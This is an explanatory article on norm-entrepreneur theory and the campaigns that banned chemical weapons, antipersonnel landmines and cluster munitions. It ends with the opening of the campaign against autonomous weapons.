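# Norm entrepreneurs promoting limits on advanced AI

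## What norm entrepreneurs are and how their success is judged

A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as a state or a company. Since the early 2010s, scientists, nonprofit groups, campaign coalitions and some governments have tried to establish norms that limit artificial intelligence (AI). Some want limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Others want limits on the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. Scholars developed the vocabulary for such efforts by studying older causes, including votes for women, the protection of wounded soldiers and the fight over whaling.

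The term "norm entrepreneur" comes from *Social Norms and Social Roles*, an essay by the legal scholar Sunstein (1996), which defines norms, roughly, as social attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought to do. Many people follow a norm they would happily see disappear because they would lose approval by speaking against it, so a norm can seem secure and still be fragile. Norm entrepreneurs exploit this fragility. Once a few people openly reject the old norm, others risk less disapproval by joining them, so more people join, and eventually those who keep to the old norm face disapproval instead. Sunstein called this process a norm bandwagon, and a rapid shift across a society a norm cascade. Pozen (2008) cites a later book by Sunstein that presents Martin Luther King Jr. as the exemplary norm entrepreneur.

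Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, applied the idea of norm entrepreneurs to states, and most later work in international relations either uses their account or disputes it. They distinguish norms from other rules by their moral element, since people praise those who keep a norm and blame those who break it. Norms can therefore be seen in what governments say. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep landmines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against mines, because without one the United States would not have needed to explain. This means a norm can exist even while important actors break it. Norms can also be bad, as when slaveholders thought slavery was appropriate, so calling someone a norm entrepreneur does not imply that the norm they promote is good.

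Wunderlich complains in *Dedicated to the Good?* that scholars use the term "norm entrepreneur" inconsistently and have no systematic way of applying it. In its wide sense, the term includes the entrepreneurial state, a government that puts diplomatic effort and money into promoting a norm abroad.

### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. Norm entrepreneurs matter most during emergence. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Committee used the first Geneva Convention to promote the rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. The actions of people like Dunant are very hard to explain without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. But they also calculate carefully, and they try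 to change what other people want. Dunant's colleagues had to convince commanders, who saw captured medical staff as spoils of war, that sparing them was compatible with their war aims.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, meaning a body to campaign from, with staff, money, members and access. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work inside an existing organisation, which brings resources but has its own agenda and professional habits. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. A nongovernmental organisation (NGO) can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, but its platform gives it information and a way to get that information to journalists and officials.

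Persuasion is the least developed part of the theory. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that political science has no good account of why some appeals work, but they can describe how entrepreneurs use facts, emotion and sometimes deliberate bad behaviour to get people to see something they regard as natural as wrong. Suffragettes broke windows, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike because they were contesting the standard of proper behaviour.

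Norm entrepreneurs first aim to persuade a critical mass of states. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, women's suffrage took until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. It also matters whether the adopters include critical states, those whose agreement a norm needs to achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to a ban on landmines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used mines was not. Finnemore and Sikkink also count states with unusual moral stature as critical, such as South Africa under Nelson Mandela. They do not think every critical state has to agree, since the landmine norm spread without the United States.

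They offer the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, and it should be treated as one. Any government can deny women the vote, so each state that adopts women's suffrage makes a difference. But when only a few states or companies can do what a norm would limit, sixty signatures from the others may change very little.

After the tipping point, states adopt the norm with less domestic pressure because they want legitimacy, belonging or a good reputation. Eventually people may stop debating the norm, though many norms never get that far.

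### The campaigner's tools

Framing means choosing the words and images through which people understand an issue. Opponents of what was then called "female circumcision" won little support while they used that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They won far more when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

The new name also tied their cause to human rights. This is an example of grafting, or presenting a new norm as an extension of one that people already accept. *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (Price, 2003), a review of seven books on activism across borders, gives a clearer example. Norms against extrajudicial killings emerged quickly once the issue reached the international agenda, because nobody needed to reopen the debate about the underlying human rights standards.

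Shaming means publicising how an actor's conduct falls short of a standard that it accepts or that others expect it to meet. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross collected and published information about violations to press the violators to conform. Price treats shaming as a form of coercion because it works more by attaching bad consequences to the conduct than by changing anyone's mind. It works only on targets that care about their reputation.

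Expert testimony works differently. During the Cold War, scientists campaigning for arms control got a serious hearing from leaders in both Washington and Moscow on subjects such as nuclear testing and missile defence. Matthew Evangelista's history of these scientists even credits them with making the Cold War's peaceful end possible.

Campaigners whose own government will not listen can also seek pressure from abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). *From Transnational to Transcalar*, published by E-International Relations, summarises their account of how local activists who are blocked at home turn to international NGOs, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to press whoever is blocking them. Susan Burgerman's study of El Salvador and Guatemala, where activists helped provoke outside action against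 state atrocities, suggests that the boomerang requires organised groups inside the country, a relevant international norm, and leaders who both control the armed forces and worry about their country's reputation abroad.

### Experts as a group

Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on epistemic communities defined them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. Members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. Experts who worry about the same problem but disagree about its causes do not meet the definition.

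Such groups gain influence when governments are unsure what is going on. Officials responding to a suspected threat to the ozone layer needed help to work out their own country's interest, and the people who helped them also shaped their view of it. Influence lasts longer if the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas cautions that how far states follow expert advice still depends on who holds power. The experts do not have to be natural scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

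### Moral authority and how campaigners lose it

An actor has moral authority when others listen to it because of its expertise, impartiality or principles rather than its power. Campaigners gain this authority from their knowledge, their neutrality in the dispute, and their role in speaking for the people who suffer. They can lose one of these sources and keep the others.

Expertise persuades as long as the audience takes it for objective knowledge. When something compromises that objectivity, Price notes, influence often goes with it.

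Impartiality was Amnesty International's main asset. It took no stand on political questions and worked for individuals under any type of government. An organisation loses its reputation for impartiality when it appears to serve somebody's interest. Critics in some parts of the world depict women's rights campaigns as tools of Western cultural imperialism, and money from governments, corporations or foundations can undercut a group's claim to independence. Price points out that demanding respect for individual rights is not neutral, so Amnesty could be impartial only in how it treated those who violated them.

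Campaigners' claim to speak for victims is strongest when the victims asked for help. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse, in which an international NGO starts a campaign and then looks for local partners, and argues that such campaigns have weaker claims to represent anyone. Price responds to critics who call activists unaccountable by asking whom they are being compared with, since multinational corporations also lobby and no electorate chose them. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants campaigners excluded, but it doesn't support a group's claim to speak for people it never consulted.

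Authority also depends on the audience. Sunstein's example is Nancy Reagan telling teenagers to "just say no" to drugs, which may have made drug use more attractive to many of them.

### Norm antipreneurs

Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to norm antipreneurs, actors that defend existing practice against proposed norms. Antipreneurs usually have the easier job. An entrepreneur must show both that current practice causes a serious problem and that a workable alternative exists, so an antipreneur can win by defeating either claim. People also tend to prefer what they already have, and international bodies often require consensus, a very large majority or the absence of a veto before anything changes. Delay helps antipreneurs too. Opponents in a UN budget committee spent until 2010 holding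 up a modest 2007 request for staff to promote the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must protect their populations from atrocities.

Whaling shows how far the advantage belongs to the position and not to the actor. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only by a three-quarters vote. That rule protected the whaling states until their opponents brought in new members, taking the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission cut the commercial quota to zero. From then on the same rule protected the ban, and it was Japan that had to go recruiting. (Bloomfield reckoned that with 89 members split about evenly, Japan's side needed some 45 more. At a three-quarters threshold the sum comes to about 89.)

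Clifford Bob sees much less difference between the two sides. In the international fights over gun control and homosexuality that Bob studied, both sides built coalitions, sought friendly forums and smeared their opponents. Bloomfield replies that those fields have few entrenched international rules to defend. Bloomfield's account may fit the talks on autonomous weapons, which take place in a forum that decides by consensus, while Bob's may fit general-purpose AI, where the rules are still new.

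### Five questions for any campaign

Campaigns often achieve some of their goals. Price summarises Keck and Sikkink's list of goals as putting an issue on the agenda, then changing what governments and organisations say and how they work, and finally changing policy and conduct. Five questions distinguish these achievements.

1. What exact conduct did the campaign want to limit?
2. Who adopted the limit?
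3. Did those able to do the forbidden thing adopt it?
4. Did conduct change?
5. Did the limit hold under pressure?

The wording of a limit matters because actors exploit gaps in it. The whaling moratorium made an exception for scientific research, and Japan kept whaling under that exception. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's whaling was not reasonable for its stated research aims.

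The number of states that adopt a norm can overstate its success if important states are missing. When Bloomfield wrote, over a third of states had not ratified the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Signatures are also weak evidence of behaviour. Defenders of human rights treaties with no real enforcement say that weak norms grow stronger with time, while critics say states learn from such treaties not to take international law seriously. Price thought the evidence favoured the defenders but could not settle the question until someone studied the weak norms that had disappeared.

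A single violation under pressure does not prove that a limit has failed. After Napoleon's defeat, European states gradually built a norm against organised plunder in war. Nazi Germany broke it on an enormous scale, and in 1945 the Soviet Union wanted to plunder Germany in turn. The Western allies argued against this and, in Wayne Sandholtz's reading, the norm became stronger.

### Whether the campaign was the cause

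When conduct changes after a campaign, the campaign may not be the cause. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that actors conform to norms for many reasons, including self-interest. A company that drops a product after a protest may have been losing money on it, and a government may give up a weapon it had no use for. Price raises the same doubt about the big successes of the 1990s. The landmine treaty, the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change all came when left-of-centre governments held office across the Western democracies. Price leaves open whether those governments would have done much of it anyway, or whether campaigners had helped create the favourable conditions.

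A campaign that had an effect may not have achieved it in the way it advertised. *The path of the boomerang* examines whether human rights groups that name and shame a government change its behaviour directly, or only by prompting other states and international organisations to put pressure on it. If only the indirect route works, publicity would achieve little without foreign governments willing to act on it.

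Some kinds of evidence help show whether advocates influenced an outcome. Politicians might use scientists only to justify decisions they have already made, so Evangelista looked for occasions when scientists told leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still influenced policy. Haas and colleagues compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Sunstein gives a small example of the same method. Over about a decade, smoking among Black American teenagers fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, while among white teenagers it hardly changed. Nationwide health warnings cannot easily explain that gap. A private campaign in Black communities put up posters in the Harlem subway that showed a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man lighting a Black child's cigarette. Sunstein says only that the campaign may explain part of the gap.

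Failed campaigns would be the best check, but both Price and Bloomfield find that scholars have neglected them. Temperance is one of the few that Finnemore and Sikkink mention. Many of the people who organised against slavery and for women's votes also built a powerful international campaign against alcohol, but it never reached a tipping point. Their skill as organisers therefore cannot fully explain the other two victories, and Keck and Sikkink attribute the difference largely to the issue itself.

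## How chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions were banned, 1899 to 2026

Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925 and its possession in 1993. They banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, in 2008. The gas ban took most of a century and involved officials, scientists and the chemical industry. Coalitions of NGOs and willing states secured the landmine and cluster munition bans with less than two years of negotiation each, without most of the great military powers.

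### Poison gas, 1899 to 1925

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed to the first ban, a declaration against firing shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed such a shell. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted it largely because they did not expect it to matter. The declaration applied only to wars between its parties, and stopped applying as soon as an outside state joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign.

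On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. The 1899 Hague declaration banned gas shells, so Germany could claim that using cylinders complied with its wording. German officials also attacked the idea behind it, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with howitzers. Both sides soon used gas, which killed about 90,000 people by the end of the war. In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the belligerents to give it up, but each side blamed the other and continued to use it.

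After the First World War, the chemical industry inadvertently did more to get gas banned than the Red Cross had. Manufacturers in Britain and the United States wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down in peacetime, so both publicised terrifying scenarios of future gas attacks. Opponents of gas repeated these scenarios, so nobody corrected the exaggerations, even though gas was easier to defend against than most of the new offensive weapons of the time. The lobbies had hoped that fear would bring funding for preparations, but it led to new efforts to ban gas.

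At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed an absolute ban on first use anyway. Delegates agreed because they thought they were repeating the Hague declaration of 1899 and a clause of the Treaty of Versailles, and because the ban left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use in war of poison gas and bacteriological weapons. This is an example of grafting, since each text drew authority from the one before. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to anything in the 1920s without the 1899 declaration, which its own makers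 had thought nearly worthless.

Many states, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined the Protocol with reservations that bound them only towards other parties and let them answer a gas attack in kind. The Protocol therefore in effect banned only first use, and states could legally build up stockpiles. In the United States, the army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups lobbied against ratification. Senator David Reed argued that the ban would force Americans to use shrapnel and bayonets against an enemy they could otherwise have blinded for an hour and disarmed. The Senate shelved the treaty in 1926, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

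### Why armies mostly held back

Gas did not become a routine weapon in Europe during the Second World War, although Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and many people expected that it would. Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that a chain of historical accidents led people to see gas as different from other weapons, and that this changed how leaders thought about using it. His method is what philosophers call genealogy, the study of how a moral category developed, without assuming that the thing itself made the category inevitable.

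The main rival explanation is military utility. On this view states give up weapons that do not work well, and gas drifts with the wind, burdens supply lines and does little to soldiers with masks. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies never agreed on this and that military staffs rated gas favourably on many occasions. Their best case is the Pacific war. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, and the United States did not use it, although in their view it faced no threat of retaliation in kind. (Japan did have gas, and had used it in China, so "no threat" is a little strong.)

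Other writers attribute the non-use of gas to deterrence. Fear of retaliation played a part in Europe in the Second World War, but it can't explain restraint in Korea, in the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, or in the Soviet war in Afghanistan. It also doesn't explain why leaders feared gas so much more than firebombing, which they did use. Historians often add that armies were unprepared for gas warfare in 1939. Price and Tannenwald accept this but point out that armies had neglected gas partly because it was disreputable and illegal.

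The list of victims gives the utility account some support, since Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers and Kurdish villagers had few masks and could not retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald think instead that governments regarded gas as unacceptable between "civilised" nations and less so elsewhere. Italy said that Ethiopia had not earned the rank of a civilised nation, and in 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by telling critics that they lived on a civilised continent. Both explanations predict these victims, so only cases like the Pacific can distinguish between them, and there are few such cases.

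There is better evidence that the norm grew stronger. In the 1920s a US senator could argue in public that gas was humane. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq denied using gas until the last year, then pleaded self-defence and said it supported the general rule against it. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that long disuse strengthened the taboo, because the public never got used to pictures of gassed civilians as it did to pictures of bombed ones.

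### From the Vietnam War to the Convention of 1993

During the Vietnam War the United States sprayed herbicides over forests and crops and used tear gas against enemy positions. US officials maintained that the Geneva Protocol covered neither. American biologists led the opposition. In 1967 Matthew Meselson of Harvard and colleagues delivered a petition from some 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, asking President Johnson to stop using chemicals in Vietnam and to review the whole policy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army nerve gas test site in Utah, and Congress began asking questions. The deaths had become a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem.

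In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and the first use of lethal chemical weapons, and promised to send the Protocol back to the Senate. Meselson had access that most petitioners lack because he knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. But Nixon gave up options the armed forces hardly needed and kept the tear gas and herbicides they were using. The herbicide spraying ended in 1971, after Meselson led a team of scientists that surveyed the damage in Vietnam. In 1975 President Ford renounced most first use of herbicides in war, and the long-delayed ratification of the Protocol followed. The scientists had clearly changed policy, though more slowly and less than they had asked.

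Iraq's gassing of the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, which killed thousands, made a ban on possessing chemical weapons more urgent. The ban needed the support of the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American claims to keep a reserve stock and to retaliate with chemical weapons if attacked with them.

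By then the chemical industry had gone from opposing a ban to supporting one. Its factories handle the ingredients of poison gas for ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to enter them, and the companies wanted rules that protected their trade secrets. American manufacturers helped to design and test the inspections, and in 1997 they lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

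The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out routine inspections, investigates alleged attacks and can make challenge inspections when one member suspects another of a violation. Several Arab states objected that the Convention took away their chemical weapons while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald count even this objection as a sign of the taboo's strength, because the objectors wanted to add weapons to the forbidden class and did not defend the use of gas.

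### The Ottawa process

Campaigners played a much larger part in the landmine ban. In October 1992 six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group (now MAG), Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some of them had been clearing mines or fitting artificial limbs in countries such as Cambodia, so they had information about mines that defence ministries had never tried to collect. Jody Williams, the coordinator, then expanded the network.

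The campaign first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum that decides by consensus and later hosted the talks on autonomous weapons. In May 1996, at the end of a review of the CCW's rules on mines, governments agreed that mines must be detectable and that those laid outside marked and guarded fields must self-destruct. They gave themselves up to nine years to comply with the main requirements. A ban was never achievable there because any state could block stronger rules.

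That October, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that said they wanted a ban. Fifty took part and 24 more observed. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by inviting them all back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had yet to be negotiated. He had not cleared this with Canada's allies, and some of them were furious. The United States and France preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another body that requires consensus.

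Austria wrote a draft treaty, and a core group of small and middle-sized states held a series of meetings to develop it. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, only governments that had already endorsed the aim of a complete ban could participate fully. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The campaign attended as an observer and could report within the hour which governments were weakening which provisions. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and permission to keep mines that protect its anti-tank systems. The other governments refused, and it withdrew its proposals. The campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize in October, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty on 3 and 4 December. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

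### Price on how the campaign worked

Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) explains how people without armies changed what armies were allowed to own. Campaigners first made an issue out of something that governments had treated as routine. Red Cross surgeons published data on the injuries they were treating, and the campaign spread estimates of about 26,000 casualties a year and more than 100 million mines in the ground. Governments had no figures of their own to set against these. (Later surveys suggested that the second number was far too high, which did the campaign surprisingly little harm.)

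Campaigners also built networks. By 1997 the coalition had over 1,000 member organisations in some 60 countries and allies inside governments, such as the US senator Patrick Leahy, who had sponsored a halt to American mine exports in 1992. Campaigners also tied the ban to older law. The laws of war already forbade weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it. They could also cite poison gas, which states had outlawed regardless of its uses.

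The title refers to reversing the burden of proof, which usually falls on those who want change. Campaigners kept asking governments to show that they needed mines, a technique Price calls the transnational Socratic method. Few defence ministries had studies to offer. The Red Cross commissioned one from a retired British brigadier, who looked at 26 conflicts and found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided the outcome of any of them. Military officers could also argue for a ban with an authority that aid workers lacked. In April 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, published a letter calling a ban militarily responsible.

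Finally, Price points to emulation. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, other countries followed, and governments that thought of themselves as humanitarian became embarrassed not to have joined them. Emulation is the hardest of the mechanisms to demonstrate, since some of those governments may have had no use for mines anyway.

Low military utility explains the ban on landmines less well than it explains the ban on gas. Most armies had used mines for decades and thought them cheap and effective, and mines were no less effective in 1997 than in 1992. Both the argument over mines and the threat of invasion had changed. With the Cold War over, most European states no longer expected an invasion, so they gave up less by agreeing to a ban. States with a hostile army across the border, including both Koreas, India and Pakistan, tended to stay out of the treaty, and Finland joined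 only in 2012.

### The Oslo process

The cluster munition ban followed the same steps. NGOs formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. In the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, Israel fired huge numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, leaving up to a million unexploded bomblets in fields and gardens. That November, CCW members could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced that it would hold talks elsewhere. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

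Negotiators had more trouble defining cluster munitions than they had defining landmines. Several European armies owned modern cluster munitions with self-destruct devices and wanted to keep them, so the Oslo declaration promised to ban only those that cause "unacceptable harm". Negotiators then drafted a general prohibition and made the states that owned the weapons argue for each exception. Britain said that its M85 bomblets failed about one time in a hundred. A 2007 study of their use in Lebanon, published by Norwegian People's Aid, found a rate closer to one in ten, and in May 2008 Britain gave them up. The Convention on Cluster Munitions still exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs over four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

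The other big difference was that members may take part in military operations with non-members that use cluster munitions. NATO governments insisted on this clause because the United States was staying out. In return for these concessions, campaigners got stronger duties to help victims than the Mine Ban Treaty contains.

### What the bans achieved

Most of the figures for landmines and cluster munitions come from the Monitor reports that the two campaigns publish. Several of the organisations that circulate these figures founded the campaigns, but no government collects figures as complete. The reports also record the campaigns' setbacks in detail, which is some reason to trust them.

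The chemical weapons ban has the widest membership of the three. Wasil and colleagues count 193 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not members. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that members had declared.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2025, clearance teams worldwide removed and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines and made 163 square kilometres safe, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Open trade in these mines between states almost vanished. Even the United States, which has not joined the treaty, exported no antipersonnel mines for three decades, until it sent some to Ukraine in late 2024.

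Casualty figures show how much harm remains, but they are a poor measure of whether governments are keeping the ban, because they include victims of unexploded shells, improvised devices and mines laid decades ago. Common Dreams reported in December 2025 that the Monitor had recorded 165,724 people killed or injured since the treaty took effect. Recorded casualties fell to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the 2025 count at 6,929, the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half to 1,602, largely because returning refugees walked into old minefields.

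Members of the cluster munitions treaty have complied with it almost fully. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 of them have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million bomblets, and that no member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred the weapon since joining. Six members still hold live munitions for training and research, as the treaty allows. Germany holds the most, with 50, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

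States outside the convention still use cluster munitions. The weapon killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, a rise of nearly 240% in a year according to MAG (2026). The peak was 1,172 in 2022, according to B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, which never joined the convention, caused 946 of the 2025 casualties. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapon in the period the latest Monitor covers. Someone also used it in northern Mali, which is a member, but investigators could not establish who.

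### Syria and the chemical taboo

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people, perhaps over a thousand, in Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, noted that the attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not. Two months after the attack, Price (2013) argued that it was reinforcing the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in the war denied using gas, the attack was widely condemned, and Syria, under threat of American air strikes, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stocks.

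Events over the next few years weakened this argument. OPCW investigators found that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017 and had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a weak penalty but the heaviest the organisation had ever imposed. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Price can still argue that accused governments all deny using chemical weapons, and that nobody has revived the claim that gas is humane. But a norm that offenders respect only in their press statements doesn't protect people sheltering in cellars, and inspectors could do little while Russia shielded Syria in the UN Security Council.

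Still, no state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. The landmine and cluster munition bans can no longer claim as much.

### The withdrawals since 2025

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, and their parliaments approved the withdrawals by large majorities. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members before the exits took effect. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now has 162 members, and 35 states remain outside it.

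Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the treaty's prohibitions cannot lapse during a war, and several member states filed objections with the UN. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine is using antipersonnel mines, on a front where Russia has laid them in vast numbers.

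New mines are likely to follow the withdrawals. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the past year's casualties partly to the new use, production and acquisition of mines. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in late November that Europe was planning antipersonnel mines again.

Countries are also trading cluster munitions again. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* counts at least seven American transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. The Monitor has found new production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania, two of the three governments that did not endorse the Oslo Declaration in 2007. Israel, another of the nine, announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, which looked like the norm influencing a state that had never accepted it. But in September 2025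 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. Three months later, the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia joined it, while 138 states voted in favour.

Members have also started to come close to breaking the ban. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private companies, some from Bulgaria, a member. A draft for the September 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes the withdrawal and the new transfers and use as challenges to the norm.

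The withdrawals are evidence against part of Price's account of 1997. If governments had come to see mines as unacceptable, a worse threat should not have changed their minds so quickly. All five countries that left are on or near Russia's border, as the military explanation predicts. When campaigners asked generals in the 1990s why they needed mines, few had a good answer, but after 2022 the Finnish and Polish generals did. In Price's favor, 162 states have stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia, and the departing governments pleaded necessity rather than arguing that the ban had been a mistake from the start.

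The two campaigns won by bypassing the states that made and used the most weapons. Whether that could work for AI is a separate question. Here are the answers for each ban to the five questions that apply to any campaign.

| | Chemical weapons | Antipersonnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conduct does the limit cover? | Use in war (1925); also development, production, possession and transfer (1993) | Use, production, possession and transfer | The same, with an exception for some weapons that have few, self-targeting submunitions |
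| Who adopted it? | 193 states | 162 states, down from 166 | 112 states |
| Did those able to do the forbidden thing adopt it? | Nearly all, including the United States, Russia and China | Many European producers did; the United States, Russia, China and India did not | Britain, France and Germany did; the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not |
| Did conduct change? | Yes: members destroyed all declared stocks | Yes among members, and open trade nearly stopped | Yes among members; 18 outside states still produce or reserve the right to |
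| Did it hold under pressure? | Syria broke it repeatedly; no state has left | Five states left, and Ukraine uses mines while still a member | Lithuania left; no confirmed use by a member |

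## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 several veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns turned to autonomous weapons, which, as far as they knew, no army had yet fielded. A few academics had already raised the alarm. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They had expertise but no organisation that could carry a proposal through the UN.

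In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The report argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian harm against military gain, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for what the machines did. Some experts at the time expected such weapons within 20 to 30 years. Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban any weapon outright.

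In April 2013 ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and other NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the landmine campaign. Jody Williams, who had led that campaign, helped start the new one, and Mines Action Canada joined. The coalition also adopted the landmine campaign's structure: a small steering committee, member organisations that lobby their own governments, and campaigners at every UN meeting.

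### The two demands

At first the coalition asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. By about 2019 it wanted a treaty in two parts. The first would prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control, and any system that targets people. The second would permit other autonomous weapons if humans keep control of them, for example by limiting the types of target they attack and where and for how long they operate. Such a treaty would allow a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles but prohibit a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers.

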